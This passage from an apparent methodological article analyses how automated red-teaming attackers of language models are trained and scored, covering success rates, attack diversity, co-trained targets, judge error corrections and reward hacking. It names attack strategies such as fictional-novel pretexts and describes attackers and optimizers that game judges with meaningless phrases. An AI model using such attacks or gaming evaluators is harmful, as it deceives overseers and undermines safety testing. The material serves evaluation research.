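The number of attempts also matters when comparing the automated attacker with people. In a pilot study, 16 of the researchers and their colleagues tried 100 prompts on the same model, and none drew a response that the classifier rated as more likely toxic than not. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence of the strength of automated red teaming. But if each human prompt had the same 0.5% chance of success as the attacker's, there would be a 61% chance that all 100 would fail. The attacker may have done better only because it made 400 times as many attempts.

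Yields can still show differences that success rates don't. In further tests on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, Hong and colleagues gave each method 120,000 attempts. The curiosity-driven attacker found around 50,000 different prompts whose responses scored above 0.9 for toxicity, compared with around 500 for the competing methods. On Vicuna, the baseline that rewards varied responses had a higher success rate than the curiosity-driven attacker, but most of the baseline's successful prompts were identical.

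The figure of 50,000 comes from exact string comparison, so two prompts that differ by one word count as two. Merging near-duplicates would probably lower the count. The number of prompts found can also vary enormously between runs of the same method. Four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning on GPT-3.5 found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts. The mean is over 2,100, but three of the four runs found fewer than 70.

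### Turning a log into an attacker

If an attacker could reproduce the variety of a whole training log, its user would not have to choose between a varied log and a repetitive checkpoint. The two-stage method of Lee and colleagues is a way to build such an attacker. It trains a fresh attacker to imitate the successes of a first run.

The first run uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead pushes the attacker towards whatever earns the highest reward. With a GFlowNet, two attacks with equal rewards should end up equally common, even if the attacker found one long before the other. The reward combines the judge's toxicity scores for five responses with the attack's probability under the starting model, and this probability term favours natural language.

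This balance is hard to achieve because the attacker becomes repetitive if the reward puts too much weight on toxicity, and most attacks fail if it puts too little. Lee and colleagues therefore don't keep the first attacker, only those of its attacks that have a toxicity score above 0.7 and are sufficiently probable under the starting model.

In the published settings, the first run has 5,000 updates with 128 attacks each. About half of these attacks are new and the rest come from a store of earlier attacks, so the run produces roughly 320,000 new attacks. The 9,021 attacks collected against Llama-2-7b-chat are about 3% of these.

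The second stage takes another 1,000 training steps. Every attack in the collection has equal weight, regardless of which version of the first attacker wrote it. A perfect imitator of C's log would write all five templates equally often, and its diversity would be 0.80 both in the log and in use. Real imitators are imperfect, but they can also write new attacks that resemble the collected ones.

Lee and colleagues score new attacks generated by the finished attacker, so its success rate and mean cosine distance both describe the attacks a user would receive. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the second attacker had a success rate of 62.71% and a mean distance of 0.68.

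Neither success rate nor diversity is enough on its own to evaluate an attacker, because an attacker can do well on one and badly on the other. An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98.45% of the time against Gemma-2b-it, but its prompts were almost identical. The curiosity-driven method produced diverse prompts, with a mean distance of 0.85 between them, but found no successful attacks against Llama-2-7b-chat in these tests.

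The 0.68 is also weak evidence of how this attacker compares with Tava's, whose final mean distances were about 0.14. The two studies use different embedding models, and Lee and colleagues compare attacks on any topic, while Tava compares only attacks on the same goal. It would be more useful to compare the mean distance of the 9,021 collected attacks with that of the second attacker's own output, which would show how much of the log's variety remained after retraining.

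### Rewarding variety during training

A reward for variety might make retraining unnecessary, but the results so far are mixed. Padmakumar and colleagues measured how similar the successful attacks on each goal were to one another. Reinforcement learning alone did not make the attacks more varied. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

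Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. So success and variety do not always conflict, even though they moved in opposite directions in Tava's runs. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Each request to Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker includes a specific example of the goal and a suggested disguise, drawn from lists of about 100 examples and 20 disguises per goal, and these changing instructions allow its attacks to vary. Tava's attacker received only the goal and had to choose its own strategy.

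Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for diversity. They had the untrained model write a set of reference attacks and rewarded the attacker for differing from them. An attacker could earn this reward by writing one text unlike all the reference attacks, so it is not quite a reward for variety. In terms of the earlier formula, it encourages distance from the first phase but not spread within the current one.

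The reward nevertheless worked in one setting, where Qwen3-8B was the attacker's starting model, the target and the judge. The attacker succeeded slightly less often on the goals used in training but more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. However, the team could not identify anything new in the attacks when they read examples.

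In another setting, with Gemma-3-12b-it as target and judge and three passes through the training data instead of one, the same diversity reward made training collapse. The attacker's success rate on the training goals became extremely low, although this had been the team's best setting without it. The balance between the success and diversity rewards may be the cause. The paper gives the reward for a successful attack as 0.2 in these tests, but elsewhere gives 1.0 for the best setting. At 0.2, the diversity term could easily have outweighed success. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that further tuning might prevent the collapse, but they lacked the computing power to try it. Each result comes from a single run, so a second run in either setting might have turned out differently.

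## Targets that change and attackers that adapt in use

An attacker's success rate depends on its target, and some programs train the two together. The training log then records each version of the attacker against the version of the target at that point, so a change in the rate could come from a change in either the attacker or the target.

Suppose the bank trains its chatbot and attacker together for five rounds and saves a copy of both in each round. It then tests each saved attacker on several of the saved chatbots, always with the same goals. The figures are invented.

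| Chatbot under attack | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one from the same round | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The one from round 1 | 30% | 57% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| The one from round 3 | 5% | 13% | 30% | 57% | 80% |
| The one from round 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 13% | 30% |

The training log contains only the top row, where the attacker's success rate stays at 30%, but against the chatbot from round 3 that rate rose from 5% to 80%. The log is flat because the chatbot improved as fast as the attacker, but it would also be flat if neither had learned anything.

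One extra test per round separates the two sides. Let s(π, M) be the success rate of attacker π against target M. If the attacker updates before the target, the change in the logged rate from one round to the next is

$$s(\pi_{t+1},M_{t+1})-s(\pi_t,M_t)=\underbrace{s(\pi_{t+1},M_t)-s(\pi_t,M_t)}_{\text{effect of the attacker's update}}+\underbrace{s(\pi_{t+1},M_{t+1})-s(\pi_{t+1},M_t)}_{\text{effect of the target's update}}.$$

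Between rounds 1 and 2, the attacker's update adds 27 points, which the chatbot's update then removes. The log has every figure except the 57%, which the bank gets by running the new attacker against the old chatbot.

Adding up the attacker's gains over many rounds can still mislead. Suppose the attacker knows two disguises and the chatbot can only learn to block one at a time. The attacker gains by switching to the disguise that works. The chatbot then learns to block that one but forgets how to block the other, so the attacker switches back. Both sides gain in every round, but after two rounds they are back where they started. Tests against one saved version of the chatbot would reveal this, because the attacker's success would go up and down without any lasting rise.

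Bullwinkel and colleagues start co-training with an attacker that has already trained against a fixed target, so its reward is high at first. The reward falls as the target learns to refuse, then fluctuates and levels off after about 500 steps. They take this to mean that neither model is still improving, and they keep the target's checkpoint from the start of the plateau. But the reward would also level off if both models were improving at the same pace. They also have a better reason for stopping there, which is that a target trained for too long against one narrow attacker may learn to resist only that attacker.

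They tested the chosen checkpoint on fixed sets of attacks, so their evidence about the target doesn't depend on the curve. When the target trained with the larger of two attackers, its failure rate on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of older "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are unlike the attacks it had trained on, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They report no such test for the co-trained attackers, and all the attacker success rates in the paper come from attackers that trained against a fixed GPT-4.1.

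### Three opponents

An evaluator can score an attacker against three kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | What it is | What success against it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Current target | The target as it stands at that point in training | How the two sides compare at that moment |
| Frozen target | One saved copy, used for every checkpoint | Whether the attacker has improved against that copy |
| Cross-hardened target | A target that learned to refuse attacks found by another method | Whether the attacker finds weaknesses that the other method missed |

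The choice of frozen target affects how clearly a test shows differences between attackers. In the bank's example, the last two attackers perform almost equally against the chatbot from round 1, and the first two perform almost equally against the chatbot from round 5. Testing against two or three saved copies of the chatbot, including one from the middle of the run, avoids both problems.

Tava's follow-up study allows a comparison between current and frozen targets in real runs. In one run the target trained alongside the attacker, and in another it stayed frozen. As in the earlier study, the training attacks went to the current version of the target, while the attacks on 26 other goals went to the original version.

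| Run | Training goals, last four updates | 26 other goals, after the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Target trained alongside the attacker | 57% to 65% | 83.7% |
| Target frozen | 51% to 67% | 67.3% |

The gap between the columns is 19 to 27 points when the target was being trained and at most 16 when it was frozen. This comparison, which the earlier study lacked, suggests that a tougher current target does lower the success rate in the log.

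It also shows that the opponent explains only part of the gap. Halfway through the frozen run, after 12 updates, the attacker succeeded in 61.1% of its attacks on the 26 goals. Its success rate on the training goals, against the same target, had been between about 19% and 41% over updates 7 to 12. One more update could explain some of that difference, but the 26 goals were probably easier for a half-trained attacker. The goals may therefore explain more of the large gaps in the three earlier runs than those runs alone suggested.

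The target in these runs was a fairly weak opponent, and each of its updates took only about 12 optimizer steps. From the eighth round on, it favoured the preferred response in all of the last 20 training pairs of each update, but more than half of the attacker's new attacks still succeeded, so doing well on its training examples had not made it resistant to new attacks.

### Active Attacks and the ratio of 440

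In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) retrain the target to push the attacker towards new weaknesses. An attacker trains for 1,000 steps, and the program stores its successful attacks. The program then trains the target to refuse every stored attack, which removes the reward for attacks of those kinds. It also resets the attacker to the starting model, so that nothing the last attacker learned carries over to the next. The whole run takes 5,000 steps, and retraining the target adds only about 6% to the time.

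The method produces a pool of attacks collected across the chain of attackers. The last attacker alone would be a poor substitute because it trained only against a target that had already learned to refuse the easier attacks, so it may never have tried them. Yun and colleagues therefore train one more attacker to imitate the whole pool, and score that one. They compare it mainly with the two-stage GFlowNet method described earlier, which also ends by training an imitator but leaves the target unchanged.

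To compare the two methods, they collected 1,024 attacks with each and trained a separate copy of the target to refuse each collection. They then attacked both copies with both methods. The results below are averages over three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model.

| Target trained to refuse | GFlowNet attacks succeed | Active Attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet attacks | 0.20% | 31.28% |
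| Active Attacks | 0.07% | 0.81% |

The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. The two figures come from different attackers on different targets, so the ratio combines the strength of the new attacks with the strength of the refusal training based on them. If that training made the target refuse nearly everything, the ratio would be very large even if the attacks were ordinary.

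The ratio is also very unstable because its denominator is close to zero. With 1,024 attacks in each of three runs, 0.07% is about two successes in total. The published standard deviation is consistent with two successes in one run and none in the others, so the ratio may be undefined in two of the three runs. One fewer success would have doubled the overall ratio to about 960, and one more would have cut it to 320. The numerator also varies, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points between runs.

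Three other targets in the paper show the same instability.

| Target | Active Attacks on the GFlowNet-hardened copy | GFlowNet attacks on the other copy | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | 31 points | About 450 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% | 24 points | Undefined |
| Gemma-3-4b | 26.17% | 0.65% | 26 points | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | 31 points | 120 |

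The differences are similar for all four targets, but the ratios range from 40 to infinity. A report that gives all four cells of the two-by-two table doesn't need the ratio.

A fairer test of the attackers would use a target that learned from neither of them. The paper's appendix contains such tests, on copies of each target that Yun and colleagues hardened with attacks from four other methods. Two of these methods produced attacks that rarely worked, and training on those attacks hardened the targets much less. The table gives averages over the four targets for the other two methods, which use reinforcement learning.

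| Target trained to refuse | GFlowNet attacks succeed | Active Attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original target) | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Attacks from plain reinforcement learning | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Attacks from a curiosity-driven method | 39.2% | 48.5% |

When both attackers face the same hardened target, Active Attacks succeeds on average about 1.5 times as often as the GFlowNet attacker in one case and 1.2 times as often in the other. It leads in seven of the eight comparisons, although the smaller average lead is not much larger than the variation between runs. The GFlowNet attacker does better against the original targets, so someone testing a chatbot with no special training would have picked it over Active Attacks, but would probably have chosen differently for a hardened chatbot.

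The pooled attacks look most valuable as training data. Targets trained on them refused 99.7% of attacks on average across all the methods. However, a target can reach such a figure by refusing too much. The team checked for side effects on six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, none of which tests whether the model still answers harmless questions that sound risky. One of the published "attacks" asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labeled as specialized advice. Learning to refuse that question would make a chatbot less useful without making it safer.

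### Whether a changing target keeps the attacker varied

If the target keeps learning to refuse the trick the attacker uses most, the attacker will presumably need other tricks. Tava's two runs seem at first to support this. After 12 updates, attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the untrained attacker's variety that remains, was 0.496 with the frozen target and 0.891 with the changing one.

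Each of these figures comes from a single run. The 95% interval for the difference, from 0.27 to 0.52, accounts for the choice of goals but not for variation between runs, which was considerable. The runs had the same settings and seed until the target's first update, which came after the attacker's second update. By then their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The frozen run's first two updates had also moved the attacker much further from its starting model than nearly all later ones did.

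The three runs from the earlier study, all with a changing target, had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, so the new run, at 0.891, was unusually varied for a run with a changing target. The frozen run was about 0.22 below the average of those three, compared with 0.40 below the new run. A gap of 0.22 is still clear, but there is only one frozen run to compare.

After 24 updates the gap had almost disappeared, with ADRs of 0.519 and 0.552. The attacker with the changing target fell below an ADR of 0.75 six updates later than the other, so at most the changing target delayed the decline. Tava had planned to compare the attackers at 12 updates and decided to continue after seeing the results, so the later figures are exploratory.

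After 12 updates, the attacker with the frozen target succeeded 61% of the time and the one with the changing target 50%, so comparing them after equal numbers of updates also mixes variety with progress. Comparing checkpoints with similar success rates removes this problem. Where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.87 with the changing target and 0.64 with the frozen one, from at most four checkpoints each. Where at least 70% succeeded, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51. The changing target seems to have helped in the middle of training but not once the attacker was strong.

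It is also unclear how updating the target helped. Attacks resembling the attacker's recent successes succeeded 14.1 percentage points more often than other attacks just after an update, and 12.7 points more often at other times. If the updates had forced the attacker to find new attacks, that advantage should have shrunk just after an update, so they apparently did little to change which attacks worked. Slower learning can also delay the loss of variety. A third run, with the attacker's learning rate halved, still had an ADR of 0.995 after 12 updates, when only 16% of its attacks succeeded, but its ADR had fallen to 0.705 after 24.

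Bullwinkel and colleagues list the loss of variety as a problem of co-training, but they measured it in attackers trained for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. They compared ordinary training with two remedies meant to keep the attacker's word choice more random.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
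| With a bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| With rebalanced updates | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Neither remedy made the attacks much more varied in meaning, and the bonus lowered the success rate by ten points. The comparison doesn't include the untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety training had removed. The evidence that training reduced variety is that word choice became less random as training went on, and that in the samples the team read, the attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also used documentaries and training courses as pretexts, but the underlying trick was the same.

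Both studies therefore found that attackers were narrow when the target did not change. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a varied pool of targets, but tested neither.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

An attacker's behaviour may keep changing after training ends, even though its weights no longer do. Many attackers use the target's response to a failed attack to write the next attack. The fifth attack on a goal then depends on the first four, and can have a quite different chance of success.

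Bullwinkel and colleagues tested attackers with a single message and in conversations of up to five messages, where the attacker could read each reply. The results are for Qwen2.5-14B attacking GPT-4.1 on goals from AdvBench.

| Attacker | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.3% | 59.1% |
| Trained | 79.1% | 90.0% |

Moving from one message to a conversation raised the untrained attacker's success rate by 36 points with no change to its weights. The gain could come from reading the target's replies, from having more chances, or from both. If every goal were equally hard, five independent messages with a 23.3% chance each would succeed at least once 73% of the time, which is more than the conversations achieved. Goals differ in difficulty, so the true figure for five independent messages would be lower. The paper doesn't report that figure, but comparing it with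 the conversations' success rate would show whether reading the replies helps.

The rival attacker SEMA writes all its messages in advance, without seeing any replies, so its results give limited evidence on whether reading replies helps. With the same starting model, SEMA succeeded on 92.5% of the AdvBench goals, compared with 90.0% for the attacker that reads replies, and on 84.5% of the HarmBench goals, compared with 91.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that reading replies helps with unfamiliar goals, which would fit the HarmBench result. But the two attackers also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies.

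Other attackers use a record of their own attempts. Beutel and colleagues train theirs to make a series of attacks toward the same goal. After each attack, the attacker receives feedback on whether the attack worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, along with an instruction to make a different one. The attacker trained on series of five attacks, but the tests used series of ten, so in the second half of each test its history was longer than any in training.

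Beutel and colleagues call each attack in a series a "step", and their appendix plots cumulative success against the number of steps. The curve shows the share of goals on which a fully trained attacker has succeeded at least once by a given step, though readers used to training curves could mistake it for progress during training. Like ASR@k, the curve can never fall, so a rise doesn't show that later attacks are better than earlier ones.

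The earlier formula for ASR@k assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply here. Let q_j be the chance that attempt j succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. For a single goal, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-q_j).$$

Suppose three attackers each have a 10% chance of success on the first attempt. The first learns from refusals, so its chances rise to 20% on the second attempt and 30% on the third, and it succeeds at least once 50% of the time. The second starts fresh each time, so its chance stays at 10%, and it succeeds at least once 27% of the time. The third mostly repeats itself after a failure, so its chance might fall to 2% on each later attempt, giving it a cumulative success rate of 14%.

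A single checkpoint can have several success rates, depending on which attempts count. When Beutel and colleagues tried to draw unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo, they averaged the success rate over all ten attempts.

| Attacker | Average success over ten attempts | Average distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 |
| Trained on series of attacks | 86% | 0.15 |
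| Trained on series, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 |

The curiosity-driven attacker succeeded very often on its first attempt but less often on later ones, so its average success rate understates how well it would work for a user who needs one attack per goal. Its three training runs also differed greatly. When at least one of ten attacks had to succeed, both plain reinforcement learning and training on series reached 100%. On that measure, an attacker that writes almost the same attack ten times can score as well as one that varies its approach.

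The variety of the attacks also depends on the memory. Only the series-trained attackers wrote more varied attacks as a series went on, even though the other attackers' instructions were to write something different each time. Because the tests ran at temperature 0, where the attacker always picks its most likely words, a series-trained attacker would probably keep repeating its first attack if someone deleted the history after every attack and kept the instructions the same.

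### Fixing the whole procedure

For attackers like these, fixing the weights is not enough to make a success rate reproducible. The tester has to fix the whole procedure and start every new trial from the same state. If A is the procedure, m₀ its memory at the start and B its budget of queries to the target, the fixed-attacker rate becomes

$$F(A,M)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[P\big(A\text{ succeeds at }g\text{ within }B\text{ queries}\mid\text{memory starts at }m_0\big)\Big].$$

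The procedure includes the attacker's weights, instructions and temperature, the feedback it receives, and the rule for when it stops. Some attackers, such as GPT-Red, try drafts on the target before submitting an attack. The budget has to include these drafts, since they reveal as much about the target as any other query. The budget also has to match the intended use. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their conversational attackers with three messages and tested them with up to five, and the 90.0% figure applies only to the five-message limit.

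Feedback to the attacker is easy to overlook because it often comes from the judge. In Beutel and colleagues' program, the attacker receives the message "Success!" whenever its reward is above 0.1, but the tests for unsafe responses count an attack as successful only above 0.5 on a moderation score. The attacker may therefore receive a success message for an attack that the evaluation counts as a failure. Running the attacker later with a different judge, or with none, changes the procedure, so the published success rate may not apply.

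When an attacker keeps its memory from one goal to the next, the success rate for the whole run again averages over an attacker that is changing. Suppose the bank's attacker keeps a notebook of disguises that have worked. Starting with an empty notebook, it succeeds on 6 of the first 20 goals and 12 of the last 20. The overall rate of 45% doesn't describe the attacker with either an empty or a full notebook, and it might change if the goals came in a different order. If the bank then uses the same attacker on a second chatbot without clearing the notebook, the second chatbot will look weaker than it is.

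To deal with this, the bank can restore the same notebook, empty or full, before each goal and measure the rate for that notebook. Or it can treat the 40 goals as one trial, because the attacker is meant to learn as it goes, and repeat the whole campaign several times from an empty notebook with the goals in random order. The second approach requires much more testing, since each campaign yields only one independent result.

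Counting individual attacks instead of whole series makes results look more precise than they are. Beutel and colleagues' test on unsafe responses had 654 goals, with a series of ten attempts at each, or 6,540 attacks for each trained attacker. The attempts within a series depend on one another, so the margin of error should be based on the 654 series. The paper's error bars instead come from training each attacker three times, so they show how much the result varies when the training is repeated.

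The target can also change during a test. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, or that blocks an account after repeated suspicious requests, may treat the fortieth goal differently from the first, so the tester should open a fresh account for each trial. If the supplier updates the chatbot halfway through the test, the tester needs a separate success rate for each version, because the two versions are different targets.

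## Whether a score holds for new goals, judges and targets

Suppose the bank keeps its attacker's whole procedure the same, repeats the test and again finds that 40% of attacks succeed. The score is reproducible, but it may still be a poor guide to next year's results. By then the bank will have new goals and a chatbot with a new filter, and a person instead of a classifier may judge the responses. The 40% may also be too high today if the bank chose this checkpoint of the attacker because it had the best score.

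### Goals the attacker has not practised

Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker to handle goals it had never seen, then tested it on such goals. They took the goals from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for weaknesses. Most of the training goals were kinds of offensive text, such as insults, threats and slurs, but a few were not, such as Windows 10 product keys. The unseen goals were mostly about code, such as malware and programs that import nonexistent packages.

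The team trained different versions of an attacker, all starting from Qwen3-8B, against Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B. The training judge was either Qwen3-8B or the target itself, and it answered five yes-or-no questions about each response. To choose a checkpoint, the team gave the attacker 100 validation prompts and had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the results with the same kind of questions. They kept the checkpoint with the highest average success against Qwen3-8B and Gemma.

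The final tests used the same two targets, with 1,000 new prompts for the training goals and 29,400 for the unseen ones. For the unseen goals, garak's detectors replaced the judge. They use fixed rules, such as searching for patterns that look like code.

| Goals | Who decided success | Untrained attacker | Chosen checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals | Language model with questions | 33.89% | 85% | 51 points |
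| Unseen goals | garak detectors | 20.87% | 29.35% | 8 points |

Training helped on unseen goals, but the gain was about a sixth as large as on the training goals. Some of that shortfall may come from the detectors, because the goals and the judge changed together. When the team read the responses to malware attacks scored as failures, many contained code that the detectors had missed. On some other unseen goals, both attackers scored zero because the step that wrote the prompts had altered the goal. For example, one detector looked for an image link that would leak personal data, but the prompts didn't make clear that the target had to produce an image. Running garak's detectors on the training goals too would have helped separate the effect of new goals from the effect of a new judge.

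The 85% also comes from fairly familiar material. The team built each prompt by combining an example with a disguise, and trained on 97% of the prompts for the training goals. If they split the prompts at random, nearly every example and disguise in the test had already appeared in training, though not in the same combination. A bank that launches a new product should expect a result closer to the one for unseen goals.

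The attacker was most successful on the training goals after three passes through the training data, as the validation score predicted, but its success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that it began to overfit after the first pass. A validation set made from the training goals can't detect this problem.

Validation also favoured an attacker that scored lower on unseen goals. That attacker, trained against Gemma, succeeded in 29.35% of its attacks on those goals, while the best checkpoint trained against Qwen3-8B succeeded in 37.8%. An evaluator who wants an attacker for new goals therefore needs validation goals that are also new, and a further set of goals for the final score. The Qwen3-8B checkpoint was singled out using its test results, so its 37.8% needs to be checked on a further set too. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference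 between the two attackers may be luck.

### How judge errors change a score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

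$$m=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose the bank's attacker actually succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The measured rate is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, close to the true rate. Training then teaches the attacker to elicit harmless responses that the judge mislabels as harmful, and the FPR rises to 0.30. The measured rate is now 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, nearly double, although the attacker still succeeds only 20% of the time.

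If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

With an FPR of 0.30, the correction gives the correct 0.20. But if the bank checked the judge before training and still uses the old FPR of 0.05, it gets 0.44, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. People need to check the judge on responses to the attacker being scored.

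Even then, the correction can be imprecise. If people read 100 real failures and find that the judge passed 30, the true FPR could plausibly be from 0.21 to 0.39, so the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 0.30 down to 0.06.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well automated judges agree with people, offers a correction that requires less human reading. People read only the responses that the judge marked as successes. The share that are real successes is the judge's precision, and multiplying the measured rate by the precision gives the corrected rate. In the example, precision falls from 0.82 before training to 0.43 afterwards, so the corrected rate after training is 0.42 × 0.43, or 0.18. This is slightly below the true rate of 0.20 because it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. The estimate also varies less, since reading 100 marked successes would put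 it between about 0.14 and 0.22.

A judge's error rates can differ between targets as well as between attackers. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true rate of 0.50, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's responses correctly. But the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 for one target and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

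### Attackers that learn to fool the judge

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of achieving what it is supposed to measure. In an early experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded an attacker whenever garak's malware detector found code in the response. The attacker learned to make a vague request for a security script, and the detector counted ordinary code as a success. When the team later trained on many goals and had a judge answer questions instead of using a detector, they found no significant examples of reward hacking.

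*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests published defences with strong attacks, describes an attacker that raised its score through repetition. The repetition exploited a known bias of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The paper recommends reading the attacks as well as tracking the score.

Liu and colleagues found 274 cases in the bank's tests where the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, credited an attack with breaking a policy that the chatbot's response did not break. The chatbot may have done something else wrong in these cases, or nothing at all. One of the researchers read all 274 and confirmed the errors. But the team picked these cases because the judge's explanations looked suspicious, so the count doesn't show how common such errors were. It also doesn't show that the attacker learned to cause them.

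A second judge, Jev, rejected 223 (81%) of the 274 false successes. Jev is stricter than Opus overall, and rejected about a third of all the successes that Opus had credited in a larger set of responses. But it rejected a much higher share of the false ones, so strictness probably doesn't fully explain its advantage. Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus on 92% of responses after training on its judgements, but it may also have learned Opus's mistakes.

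None of these studies measured the judge's FPR at the start and end of training, so the rise from 0.05 to 0.30 is still an invented example. The closest measurement comes from outside red teaming. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to improve its score. The program found terms that made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, and made the agent include them in a standard opening to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the opening was meaningless.

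*A Coin Flip for Safety* has far more human labels, but it tested search procedures and repeated sampling, not trained attackers. The study ran five attack methods on four open models. An automated judge first selected responses that it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but its description of the labels also indicates that most were harmless.)

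The study then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, they did only slightly better than guessing. The first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, so the four judges might do better on unfiltered responses. But success rates count the kind of response that passed the first judge, so errors on this subset affect them directly.

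The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. In the paper's main example, repeated sampling with small random changes to the request had the highest measured success rate but the lowest rate after correction for precision. This method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives it many chances to find a response that the judge wrongly counts as a success. There was no clear sign that such errors became more common as the search went on, since neither the judges' scores nor the harmfulness that people saw rose consistently.

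Judge errors during training also affect which attacks the attacker writes. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which uses a judge to guide attacks over long conversations, points out that a noisier judge would lead to different conversations. Rescoring the old conversations with a better judge would correct the count of successes, but it wouldn't show what the attacker would have done with better feedback. That requires running the attack again with the better judge.

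In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained attackers in English and Turkish, with either Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard as the judge. The attacker trained with Llama Guard had the higher success rate in Turkish but the lower one in English. The paper doesn't describe scoring both attackers with the same judge, so the difference could come from the attackers or from the scoring.

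### Checking the judge

One safeguard is a judge that plays no part in training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used GPT-4o as such a judge for an attacker trained on conversations, and human ratings substantially agreed with the automated scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, also uses an independent judge to separately evaluate the cases where training raised the reward. If many of those responses are bad, the reward is probably at fault. The same check would work for attacks whose scores rose during training.

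Bullwinkel and colleagues try to stop attacks from exploiting the reward by drifting to an easier goal. Their judge marks each response separately for how well it fits the goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The reward is the mark for fit multiplied by the sum of the other two, so a harmful response to the wrong request earns nothing. This should help, but all three marks still come from the same judge.

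Using several judges may help less than expected, because they can share the same weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still consistently wrong. Agreement can also be high by chance. If two judges each mark 95% of responses as failures at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, would be zero in this case. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses three judges, found that high agreement between judges could occur with a kappa close to zero.

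Human checks of a judge need enough cases to reveal a bias. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, compared its judge with people on 100 randomly chosen records. They agreed on 96, with a kappa of 0.911, and in all four disagreements the judge counted a success that people rejected. These figures imply that either 32 or 64 of the attacks really succeeded, so the judge's false positive rate was about 6% or 11%.

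The paper reports a p-value of 0.125 and concludes that there is no evidence of a systematic difference. But with only four disagreements, 0.125 is the lowest p-value the test can produce, so the result would have been the same if the judge always erred in the attacker's favour.

### The checkpoint with the best score

Choosing the highest of many scores also makes a result look too good. Suppose the bank has 20 checkpoints that all have a true success rate of 0.50, and scores each on 100 independent goals. The standard error of each score is

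$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05.$$

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best checkpoint will score about 0.59. When the bank tests that checkpoint on new goals, its expected score is 0.50 again. Four times as many goals would halve the standard error and lower the best score to about 0.55.

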